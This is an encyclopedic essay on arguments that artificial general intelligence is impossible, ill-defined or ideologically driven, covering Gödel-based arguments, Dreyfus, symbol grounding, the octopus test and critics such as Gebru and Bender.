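# Arguments that artificial general intelligence is infeasible, undefined or a transhumanist fantasy

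## What AGI is, and the four kinds of objection to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks. The word "general" distinguishes it from software that does one kind of job. A chess program can beat any grandmaster but do nothing else, and a program that reads medical scans cannot drive a car. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* describes such systems as intelligent only within their own domains. An AGI would be able to play chess, read scans and drive, as well as do work nobody had prepared it for.

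Several of the largest AI companies say they are trying to build AGI. Critics reply that the companies cannot build it, that AGI is too vague to count as a goal, or that the companies should not be trying. Often the same critic makes all of these objections at once, which makes it hard to tell what would count as an answer.

### Where the term came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud was worried about molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that would build products from the molecular scale up and could also copy themselves. He named artificial general intelligence as a second technology that military planners had failed to think through. If a country's weapons factories could copy themselves and run without workers, its arsenal might double repeatedly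 within days. A rival that started one doubling late would be outnumbered two to one. Each side would therefore have a reason to begin the build-up early, and perhaps to strike first. Gubrud thought both technologies might arrive in the first few decades of the 21st century.

Gubrud's paper had little to do with the spread of the term. Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought would cause trouble, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was lukewarm but liked the alternatives less. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly the same idea, but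 philosophers knew that phrase as John Searle's name for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. The book came out in 2005 according to Goertzel, or 2007 according to IBM, and Goertzel heard of Gubrud only some years after choosing the title.

For a while AGI was the stated aim of a small research community, and OpenAI did the most to make it a corporate goal. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and published a charter in April 2018, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported under a headline about "real intelligence". The charter commits OpenAI to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Soon afterwards, in *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever announced a new legal structure,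 OpenAI LP, and said the company needed to raise more capital than before to pursue its AGI mission.

The wording has changed since then. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", which is a different test from doing most paid work better than people do. Fortune (2026) went through the nine annual tax returns that OpenAI had filed as a nonprofit and found that the company had changed its mission statement six times, with every mention of safety gone from the latest version. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new set of principles. The mission sentence itself remained, but heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) judged that the principles put less weight on AGI than the charter had, and more on who holds power. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence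 on National and International Security*, treats human-level AI as the declared goal of the leading companies, not just OpenAI, and thinks they will probably reach it if present trends continue.

### What a large language model is

Those trends are mostly in one technology, the large language model (LLM), which ChatGPT runs on. An LLM is a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve tasks.

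A neural network is a long series of simple calculations, mainly multiplications and additions, whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Large models have billions of weights. To process text, software first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The network takes a sequence of tokens as input and outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next.

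At the start of training the weights are random, so the network's probabilities are useless. The training program feeds in a passage, looks up the actual next token, and computes a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. For example, if the passage is "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris", a probability of 0.01 for "Paris" gives a penalty of about 4.6, and a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1. The program uses calculus to find which small change to each weight would lower the penalty, makes all those changes at once, and moves on to more text. For a large model this continues over trillions of tokens. Nobody types in rules of grammar or facts about France, and the network acquires regularities only because they help lower the penalty.

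This stage, called pre-training, produces a system that continues text but is not much use as an assistant. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, then adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. More recently, they have given models many mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check, and adjusted the weights to make correct solutions more likely. When someone uses the finished model, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Companies also add ordinary code that lets the model search the web or run programs.

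Much of the disagreement about LLMs depends on which of these stages people have in mind. "It only predicts the next word" exactly describes the goal of pre-training. It fits the later stages less well, because in those the weights change according to whether people liked an answer or whether a solution was correct. Critics and defenders dispute whether that difference matters.

### Four objections that people run together

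Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, writes that AGI has drawn unprecedented investment "despite lacking clear definition or technical feasibility", and argues that the promise of AGI serves venture capitalists and a political programme hostile to democratic regulation. That is a fair sample of how the criticism usually sounds. It contains at least three separate complaints, and evidence for one of them is rarely evidence for the others. (He does separate two of them in passing, citing one set of authors on whether the notion makes sense and another on whether anyone could build the thing.) Sorted out, the objections are these:

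1. Impossibility: no computer can have general intelligence, whatever program it runs.
2. Methods: the present approach, and LLMs in particular, will not produce it, though some other approach might.
3. Definition: the term names nothing definite, so nobody could tell whether a company had reached the goal or missed it.
4. Motives and harm: ideology drives the pursuit of AGI, or the pursuit does damage, whether or not it succeeds.

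Jobst Landgrebe, a German AI entrepreneur trained in medicine and mathematics, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, hold the impossibility objection. They argue that mathematics cannot model the living systems that produce human intelligence well enough for a computer to emulate them. If they are right, LLMs will fall short too, and more data, more chips or a different method would not help. Their case also conflicts with the definition objection, because they need a reasonably firm notion of general intelligence to prove that AGI is impossible. The strength of their argument does not depend on the motives of the people who work on AGI.

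The methods objection is much more modest. One speaker at the World Science Festival said that people make a lot of money by selling "the scaling hype", the idea that AGI requires only more data and computing power. He credited most of the progress of the last couple of years to the ordinary code around the model, such as loops, conditional statements and interpreters that run programs. He considers this classical AI, even if people don't call it that. Someone can agree with him and still be quite optimistic about AGI. If networks work better with classical code than alone, some mixture of the two may one day be generally intelligent.

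The best example of the definition objection comes from Goertzel, who supports AGI research. He grants that "general" is a problem, because no real system will ever be good at everything, and that nobody has "a totally clear idea" what intelligence means. Legg and a colleague had collected more than seventy definitions of it. Goertzel still sees no reason to give up the work, partly because he thinks one system can be more general than another even if none is completely general, and he ends his post with "Long live AGI!" A harsher critic would say that a company cannot plan for AGI, or promise it to investors, without an agreed way to tell when it has been achieved. That claim needs its own argument, because plenty of useful research has started from loose concepts.

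Gubrud shows that someone can object to AGI as harmful without accepting the other objections. He used the term himself, thought AGI was feasible, perhaps within decades, and feared it because he expected it to work. The better-known version of this fourth objection today concerns the motives for building AGI. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents a paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who trace much of the drive towards AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the 20th century, which sought to improve the human stock by controlling heredity. They blame that inheritance for systems that harm marginalised groups. Their argument is historical and moral, so even if historians confirmed all of it, engineers might still be able to build AGI.

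The objections fail in different ways. A working AGI would refute the impossibility objection, and also the methods objection if it turned out to be an LLM. It would not answer the objection about harm, and might make that objection more urgent. A good definition would answer only the third objection. Critics who want to use all four also face a tension, because "AGI is impossible" has no definite meaning if "AGI" has none. They can resolve it by arguing that, on each proposed definition, the goal is either out of reach or too trivial to deserve the name. That is a respectable position, but it takes much more work than asserting that AGI is both undefined and impossible.

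### The critics

The other authors named most often have little in common with Landgrebe and Smith. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. With Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, she wrote the 2021 paper that described LLMs as "stochastic parrots", systems that join word forms by probability without reference to meaning. Mitchell is a computer scientist who led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru. Alex Hanna, a sociologist, also worked at Google and published *The AI Con* with Bender in 2025. Torres once belonged to the longtermist movement, which gives great moral weight to the far future, and is now one of its fiercest opponents. Torres and Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies they see behind the AGI project. Iris van Rooij is a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands. She and her colleagues claim to have proved,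 using the theory of computation, that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows beyond any practical limit as the problem gets larger.

Gebru is the best known of them, partly because of how she left Google. In late 2020, managers there told her to withdraw the unpublished stochastic parrots paper or take her name off it. She refused and lost her job. According to Time, Gebru says that Google fired her, while Google says that she resigned. BOL News' *Pakistani human rights lawyer wins ‘Alternative Nobel’ award* (2026) relays an account from the foundation that later gave her a prize, which says that she would not comply "without certain guarantees" and that Google then dismissed her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research at the time, told staff that she had set conditions for staying and had said she would otherwise work towards a leaving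 date, and that the company accepted her resignation. Gebru answered that she had offered to discuss a date and had never resigned. Both sides describe her as setting conditions, but they disagree about whether that amounts to quitting. Google dismissed Mitchell a few months later, saying that she had broken its code of conduct.

In 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works outside the large companies. Hanna joined as director of research. Time describes DAIR's work on the badly paid workers, many of them in poorer countries, on whom the AI industry depends, and its research into the ideological roots of AGI. On 30 September 2026 Gebru became one of four winners of that year's Right Livelihood Award, a Swedish prize dating from 1980 that journalists often call the "Alternative Nobel". Right Livelihood honoured her "for challenging concentrated power in artificial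 intelligence" (*2026 Announcement*, 2026).

By then the argument had become much sharper. In April, according to Newswav's *OpenAI outlines plans to create superhuman AI*, OpenAI had presented its new model, GPT-5.5, as a "new class of intelligence", and Altman had written of putting "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible. Claims that AI might destroy humanity were also spreading well beyond specialists. The day after the award, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accused Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves. She called the result regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that should bind them.

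## Arguments from Gödel's theorem and from human know-how

Philosophers were already making the impossibility objection in the early 1960s, long before the companies Gebru accuses were founded, and two versions are still in use. Some argue from Gödel's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, that no machine can equal the mind. Others argue that nobody can write down ordinary competence, such as knowing which facts matter when placing a bet, in a form a computer could follow.

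### From Gödel's theorem to "the mind is no machine"

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 concern formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, precise enough that a computer could check any derivation. A system is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its denial. Gödel showed how to construct, inside any consistent system strong enough for simple arithmetic, a sentence that in effect reads "This sentence cannot be proved in this system".

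If the system could prove that sentence, it could also prove that the sentence is provable, because checking a proof is a matter of arithmetic. But that second result is the sentence's denial, and a consistent system cannot prove both. The sentence therefore has no proof in the system, and since this is what it states, it is true.

The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, turned this into an argument about minds:

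1. A machine has a definite number of parts, and therefore a definite number of starting assumptions and of kinds of operation.
2. With enough paper and patience, someone could write out everything it does as derivations in a formal system. The statements the machine can produce as true are the theorems of that system.
3. If the system is consistent and covers arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
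4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
5. The person can therefore do something the machine cannot. This holds for any machine anyone proposes, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

The natural reply is to give the machine the missing sentence as an extra axiom. Lucas answers that the enlarged machine corresponds to an enlarged system, which has its own Gödel sentence. Adding Gödel sentences forever doesn't help either, because some finite rule must generate them, and the theorem applies to the system that includes the rule. Alan Turing had already called such a victory petty, since nobody triumphs over all machines at once. Lucas thinks this doesn't matter, because he pictures a game in which the mechanist must first name one particular machine that equals the mind, and Lucas then looks for the flaw in that machine.

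Even if every step holds, the argument rules out only a machine with all human cognitive abilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* says that the argument, if correct, refutes the idea of a machine with "the same cognitive abilities as humans", which is right only if "the same" means all of them. Lucas allows that engineers could copy any single piece of mental behaviour, and that machines may outdo people in nearly all respects. An AGI that matched people at most intellectual tasks, or at what OpenAI's charter calls most economically valuable work, could lack the one ability the argument concerns without people noticing.

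Near the end of the paper, Lucas grants that a machine might become so complex that nobody could predict its behavior from its parts, and that it might then answer Gödel questions correctly. In that case, he says, its builders would have created a mind, and it would no longer count as a machine. This comes close to conceding that engineers could build AGI.

### Whether people know that they are consistent

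Step 4 depends on a condition. Gödel's reasoning establishes that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. A machine can prove that conditional statement too, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person must know that the system is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. People therefore have an advantage only if they can establish the consistency of the system that is supposed to describe their own minds. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of objections to machine consciousness, sums up the argument by saying that insightful people can intuit the consistency of "many such formal systems", but the argument works only if those systems include their own.

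Lucas reports that Putnam also suggested to him in conversation that people may be inconsistent machines. Gödel's theorem puts no limit on an inconsistent system, since every statement is provable in it. Lucas replies that human contradictions are mistakes, comparable to a machine's malfunctions, and that people give up one side of a contradiction when they notice it. An inconsistent machine would assert anything. He adds that people have to assume they are consistent to think at all.

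This is a fair account of what people try to do, but people who resolve to remove contradictions can't be sure that none remain. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which looked like common sense until it turned out to be inconsistent. Also, an inconsistent machine would assert everything only if it kept drawing consequences from its contradictions. Large language models contradict themselves fairly often and still give a sensible answer to the next question.

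The mathematician Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that the brain must exploit some physical process that no computer can simulate, and he looked for it in quantum gravity. His logic is more careful than Lucas's. He first argues that human mathematical reasoning cannot be a formal system that people could know to be sound, where a sound system is one that proves only truths. The philosopher Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts this but thinks it does not threaten the possibility of AI. People may be a sound system, F, and be unable to tell that F is sound. To reach a contradiction, they would have to know both that they are sound and that F captures their reasoning. Nobody can find out by introspection which formal system they are. People might find out by studying their own brains,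 but they would then be using information from outside F, and F could reach the same result if given that information.

Penrose thought that people could check F directly, because it would consist of axioms they could see to be true and rules they could see to be valid. Chalmers objects that this description fits a theorem-proving program but hardly fits a simulated brain, which takes in a statement, processes it and eventually outputs yes or no. Logicians can convert such a process into axioms and rules, but the rules may be about as complicated as the original process. The objection also applies to a large language model, since nobody can look at one of its weights and judge whether it is true.

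Chalmers takes a second argument in *Shadows of the Mind* more seriously. A mathematician supposes that a formal system F captures all her methods of proof. She trusts those methods, so she infers that F is sound, and that F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F", is sound too. She concludes that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, and if her supposition is right, she can prove only what F′ can. Her supposition therefore leads to a contradiction, so she is not F. The same reasoning applies to any formal system.

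Here she never has to inspect F. Chalmers replies, with help from the logician Daryl McCullough, that her trust in herself is enough to cause a contradiction even if F is left out. Take any reasoner, computer or not, that can do arithmetic, can tell what it believes, and is certain that its beliefs are consistent. Arithmetic lets it construct a sentence G which amounts to "I do not believe G". Then:

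1. If the reasoner believed G, it would also believe that it does not believe G, because that is what G states.
2. It would believe that it does believe G, because it can tell what it believes.
3. Its beliefs would then be inconsistent. It is certain that they are consistent, so it concludes that it does not believe G.
4. That conclusion is G itself. The reasoner now believes G, and has contradicted itself.

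These steps don't depend on the reasoner being a computer, so Chalmers attributes the problem to the assumption of certainty. He argues that people may well be consistent but cannot know it beyond all possible doubt.

Penrose (1996) answers that the trouble comes from letting the reasoner make assertions about anything at all. He restricts it to statements that a specified computation never halts. G is not such a statement, so the contradiction does not arise. He imagines a reasoner that asserts exactly the true statements of this kind, and shows that it can trust itself safely. But this reasoner is not a computer, and Penrose stipulates that it is always right. The example shows that some imaginable being could trust itself perfectly, whereas the original question was whether human mathematicians can. Penrose thinks they can because the whole point of proof is to instil belief, but belief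 falls well short of the certainty he needs.

He also says he has an idealised mathematician in mind. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) quotes the logician Stewart Shapiro, who asks which machine, which outputs and "what sort of human" such claims are about. A theorem about ideal reasoners has little bearing on the companies' proposal to match actual people, who get tired and make errors.

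Recent work has not rescued the argument. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) claims that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency, in a different sense from Gödel's, and that machines therefore have no special blind spot about themselves. Lucas could reply that, as the paper grants, a machine still cannot prove the sentence Gödel's theorem concerns. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) also draws on Gödel and Turing for limits on AI, but explicitly does not aim to separate machine from human reasoning.

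### Dreyfus and the problem of relevance

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, brought in the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to look at early AI. His critique, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), does not rely on Gödel's theorem. It argues that a digital computer can use information only in separate, unambiguous pieces, whereas everyday situations do not come divided up like that.

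Dreyfus gives the example of betting on a horse race. The programmer gives the computer each horse's age, jockey and past performance. Dreyfus grants that a program with these facts might do better than the average handicapper. But one of the horses may be allergic to goldenrod, or its jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and either could decide the race. A computer told to examine everything that might matter will never finish, since there is always something else to examine, while one given a short list will ignore the fight even when it decides the race. Choosing extra facts at random would not help, because the computer would need a list to choose from, and nobody can draw one up outside closed worlds like chess.

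A human bettor has no list either. Dreyfus thinks she keeps a great deal at the edge of her awareness, which he calls the fringes of consciousness, and that whatever matters there draws her attention. This claims rather too much, because a bettor who has never heard about the goldenrod will lose her money just as the program does. But if somebody mentions it, she has an impressive ability to see at once that it matters, though nobody ever taught her a rule about goldenrod.

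Dreyfus found the same difficulty in problem solving and in language. A program that plans must separate essential steps from inessential ones. If a second program makes that separation, it needs its own way of telling what is essential, and the regress continues unless a programmer decides. In language the difficulty is circular, because a word's meaning depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings depend on theirs. People manage because they resolve only as much of the ambiguity as the task requires.

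In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus put more weight on the body and on social life. People know how to carry a full cup, or how close to stand to a stranger, because they have bodies and grew up among others who do these things. They could not state most of what they know, and a rule for carrying the cup would need further rules about when to apply it. On this view, intelligent action depends on a background of skill, which adding facts to a database will not produce. Dreyfus claims that programs will not behave perfectly. This is a riskier claim than John Searle's later "Chinese room" argument, which concerns whether a program that did behave perfectly would understand anything.

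### What chess did and did not settle

Dreyfus looks worst on chess. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Dreyfus reported that the program Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960, and that in 1965 no program could play even amateur chess. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long and irritated reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter headed "Liars?" on how Dreyfus had treated Simon. In 1967 Dreyfus lost to an MIT program. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

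Dreyfus never had a firm argument about chess. He wrote that there would always be games people could win and machines could not, but on the next page he called this "only a practical objection", since a computer could in principle calculate every line of play. A few pages later he suggested that programs relying on rules of thumb would run into a limit of principle after all. Faster machines and better programs later overcame both supposed limits. That progress does not refute his horse-race example, because his general thesis concerns situations without the fixed board and fixed rules of chess.

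Dreyfus's description of how people play has held up better. He said that a good player first "zeroes in" on the part of the board where something is going on, and only then starts "counting out" the moves. Decades later, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned go with a neural network that judges positions by pattern recognition, as Wollowski (2024) notes in *Alchemy and AI*. It combined this with a search through possible moves. Dreyfus had described a good design, but he wrongly thought that digital computers could contribute only the counting.

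### Systems that learn

Each of Dreyfus's difficulties arises because a programmer has to state in advance what is relevant. Nobody has to do this for a system that learns. A large language model contains no list of facts relevant to horse races, but if a user mentions the jockey's fight, a current chatbot will usually take it into account, because training on many stories about quarrels has shaped its weights. The circular dependence between a word's meaning and its context is also less of a problem, because the network adjusts its representations of all the tokens in light of one another at each layer, so no word's meaning has to be settled first.

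Dreyfus had allowed for something like this in 1965. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, including the brain, but objected that nobody knew the equations or could solve them in a reasonable time. He also quoted the engineer Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that would work with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which describes a neural network fairly well. However, Dreyfus expected such a machine to be non-digital, and today's neural networks run on digital chips.

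In his lecture slides, Wollowski returns to the four fields where Dreyfus had found stagnation and judges that neural networks now outperform people in game playing, translation and pattern recognition, but not in problem solving. His judgment on translation is generous. His judgment on problem solving may be out of date, since he was writing in May 2024, before companies trained models heavily on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Either way, Dreyfus was wrong to think in 1965 that AI was near a barrier.

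Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer at Berkeley, looked back on the early rivalry between two schools of AI. In their account, one school relied on logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, while the other simulated neurons and took learning as its model. Hubert's sympathies were with the second school, which did without the explicit rules he had attacked. But in the 1992 edition of his book, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he doubted that it would get much further. Any set of training examples fits many different patterns, and a network has to pick up the one that people would find natural. He told the story, which may well be a legend, of a network trained to spot tanks in photographs that had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He suspected that a network would share the human inductive bias, the built-in preference for some patterns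 over others, only if it had human needs and something like a human body.

This argument differs from the one of 1965 and is weaker, because it rests on a conjecture about what it takes to generalise as people do, rather than on a regress or a circle. Experiments can count against the conjecture. Language models already count against its strong form, because they have no bodies and still make a great many of the generalisations people make. A follower of Dreyfus can answer that the models get these generalisations from text written by people with bodies, and will fail in situations nobody has written about. That is quite possible, but a prediction about where such systems will fail does not show that they must.

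The Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland defends the stronger conclusion in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020). He rejects the suggestion that deep learning has made Dreyfus obsolete. He argues that computers cannot acquire the tacit knowledge people get by living, because they are not in the world and have no body, no childhood and no part in a culture. This is a persuasive account of how people acquire their knowledge. But his conclusion also requires that nothing could acquire that knowledge, or an adequate substitute, in any other way, and human development cannot establish this because it is a single case. Robots that learn by acting would also meet part of his objection, and he would then have to specify how much of a childhood tacit knowledge requires.

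Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that AGI is in principle out of reach for AI as people now pursue it. Their argument rests on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent with goals. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and nobody can list all its possible uses in advance, because they depend on what else is to hand and what somebody wants. General intelligence, the three argue, includes finding such new uses. Organisms can do this, but in their view algorithms cannot, because an algorithm can work only with possibilities that someone has defined beforehand.

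The premise about algorithms is the doubtful one. Lucas noted in 1961 that a machine has a limited number of *kinds* of operation but can repeat them without limit. A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and can still produce sentences nobody has written before, including one that suggests wedging a door with a screwdriver, a use no programmer had to list. The three authors could reply that the suggestion only recombines what people have already said, but then they would need to show that human inventions are not recombinations too. They also hold that an organism has its own goals, because it must keep itself alive, while a program gets its goals from somebody else. (Landgrebe and Smith also appeal to the peculiarities of living things, which they consider non-ergodic, meaning that the past is not a fair sample of the future.) This contrast between organisms and programs fits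 today's systems well enough, but it matters less to a company that wants an AGI to do paid work, since the company would provide the goals.

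## Arguments that text alone cannot yield understanding

A follower of Dreyfus can say that language models get their common sense second-hand, from text written by people with bodies. Other critics argue that no amount of text could teach a system what words mean. Their argument is a version of the methods objection, because it concerns only systems that learn from text.

People often confuse this argument with John Searle's older Chinese room argument (1980), which does not depend on how a system learns. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese in a room full of rule books. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters that the rules prescribe, and passes them back. His answers convince the people outside that someone in the room understands Chinese, although nobody does. Searle thinks that a computer running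 a program is in the same position as the man. Many philosophers reply that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the books and notes, might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the books and still not understand a word. Whoever is right, the thought experiment assumes that the answers are perfect, so it puts no limit on what a machine can do.

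The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990 by asking how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up one character only leads to more characters. He concluded that at least some symbols must connect to something other than symbols, such as things the learner can see and handle.

### The octopus test

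Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied Harnad's problem to language models. (NLU is natural language understanding, and Alexander Koller is a computational linguist at Saarland University.) They objected to papers and press reports that credited models such as Google's BERT with "understanding" text. Their argument rests on these definitions:

- *Form* is anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth.
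- *Communicative intent* is what a speaker wants to achieve by speaking, for example to get a window opened. It concerns something outside language, which may be the physical world or an abstract one, such as a bank account.
- *Meaning* is the relation between the two. In symbols it is M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent that people can use *e* to evoke.
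- *Understanding* is recovering *i* when given *e*.

Understanding a speaker's intent takes more than knowing what the words mean. If a photographer asks a woman to "do a Napoleon", the conventional meaning of "Napoleon", which stays the same in every context, only lets her identify a French emperor. To work out that she should put a hand inside her coat, she has to consider the situation and guess what the photographer has in mind.

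From the definitions the argument runs as follows:

1. A language model learns only by predicting strings of text, so its training data consists of form.
2. Meaning relates form to something that is not form.
3. The data therefore contains one side of the relation and no examples of the other, which is too little to learn the relation from.
4. So the model cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives, and a sensitive enough test would expose this.

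Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot visit the islands, but he is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time he can predict how B will reply to almost anything A writes. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

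O may pass as B as long as A only wants to chat about her day. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions and asks how B's version turned out. O has never come across a coconut or a rope, but he has noticed that these words appear in the same places as "mango" and "nail", and that B used to answer messages about those with "Cool idea, great job!" He sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Later, when an angry bear chases her, A grabs some sticks and asks B how to make a weapon from them, but O has nothing useful to tell her.

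Bender and Koller argue that listening for longer would not help O. People keep having new things to say as circumstances change, so he would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This is the least convincing step in the paper, because it assumes that a system without meaning can only memorise. Their octopus already generalises from mangoes to coconuts, and they need to explain why he could not generalise to bears in the same way.

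A second example avoids the complications of human conversation. Suppose a model trains on all the correct Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees any program's inputs or outputs. Someone then asks it to run a program and give the result. Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous because nothing in the training prepared the model for it. But anyone who knows what Java code means can do it, so they conclude that the training did not teach the model that meaning.

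Proponents of this argument also cite research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Babies in English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart after short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from recordings. These results show that children need other people to learn a language, but not that every learner does. Language models can train on trillions of words, far more than any child encounters.

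### How the prediction fared

In an appendix, Bender and Koller put the octopus's problem to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They wrote the opening of a scene in which a man with only some sticks is being chased by a bear and asks a survivalist for help. GPT-2 then continued the scene. In one continuation, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In another, it was to strap the sticks to his chest. They also gave GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals", which it continued with seven, six, ten and five, and once without a number. They concluded that the sum was beyond GPT-2 and, "we would argue, any pure LM".

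That claim was already in doubt when they presented the paper in July 2020. OpenAI had just built GPT-3, a much larger model that also learned only by predicting text. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a long essay on the dispute, reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen gave GPT-3 several of the same prompts. It got the arithmetic right, and after Branwen reworked the bear prompt, it produced reasonable advice. The essay gives little weight to that advice because of the reworking and because GPT-3 had very probably been trained on the National Park Service's guidance on bears. That is fair, but the claim about arithmetic was still wrong, because it covered any model trained on text alone.

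GPT-3 was still erratic. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes a test by the economist Gary Smith, who asked it whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. GPT-3 first answered that there was nothing to worry about. When Smith kept repeating the question, it answered "That depends. Do you have a TV?", then no, then yes. He took this as proof that such systems do not know what any of the words mean. Current chatbots handle the stairs, the sum and the bear without special prompting, although their training goes well beyond predicting text.

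Bad answers from a pure language model are weaker evidence that it lacks understanding than they look. GPT-2 was trained to continue web pages plausibly, and web pages contain many jokes and bad stories. *To Dissect an Octopus* cites BERT, which filled the gap in "A robin is not a ___" with "robin" and "bird". People rarely write down dull truths about what robins are not, so training a system to predict text does little to make it favour true sentences. A model may have information and not use it because nothing in the prompt calls for accuracy.

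Bender's defence of the bear example, given in a conference chat, is that the story was meant to show what is missing from a model's input, and that whether O could fool A was not really the point. But this makes the argument much less useful for predicting what LLMs can't do. The paper's remaining prediction is that a model trained only on form will fail *some* test. No list of passed tests could refute that prediction, and it doesn't help anyone judge whether an LLM can do an accountant's job.

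Sceptics sometimes have good reason to distrust a system's success on a test. Bender and Koller cite a study in which BERT did surprisingly well at judging arguments, but fell to chance when the researchers added copies of the examples with one part negated, so that giveaway words appeared equally often with either answer. *To Dissect an Octopus* recalls a 2015 panel on puzzles that were supposed to require common sense. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped to propose them, what it would mean if a statistical system solved them. She answered that the puzzles would not be "the test we thought" they were, and she turned out to be right about those puzzles. But a critic who gives that answer every time a system passes a test is no longer treating whether it understands as an empirical question.

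### Why fluent text reads as thought

In the octopus story, the reply "Cool idea, great job!" works because A supplies the meaning herself. People have read meaning into computers' replies in the same way since the 1960s. Bender's encyclopedia entry *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA followed simple rules. If a user typed "You hate me", it swapped the pronouns and added a stock phrase to get "What makes you think I hate you?" The word "everybody" could trigger "Who in particular are you thinking of?" In its best-known version, ELIZA imitated the kind of psychotherapist who mostly turns patients' statements back into questions, so it needed hardly any information about the world.

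Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that ELIZA understood nothing. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, and psychologists were excited about using it to give more people access to therapy. The tendency to credit a fluent computer with thought has since been called the ELIZA effect.

Bender attributes the illusion of a mind behind a program's text to the way people read. Readers consider what the writer probably knows and believes, and ask what someone like that must have been trying to convey, rather than simply decoding the words. This requires them to imagine a mind behind the text, and they do it by reflex even when a program produced it. The chat window and the word "I" strengthen the illusion.

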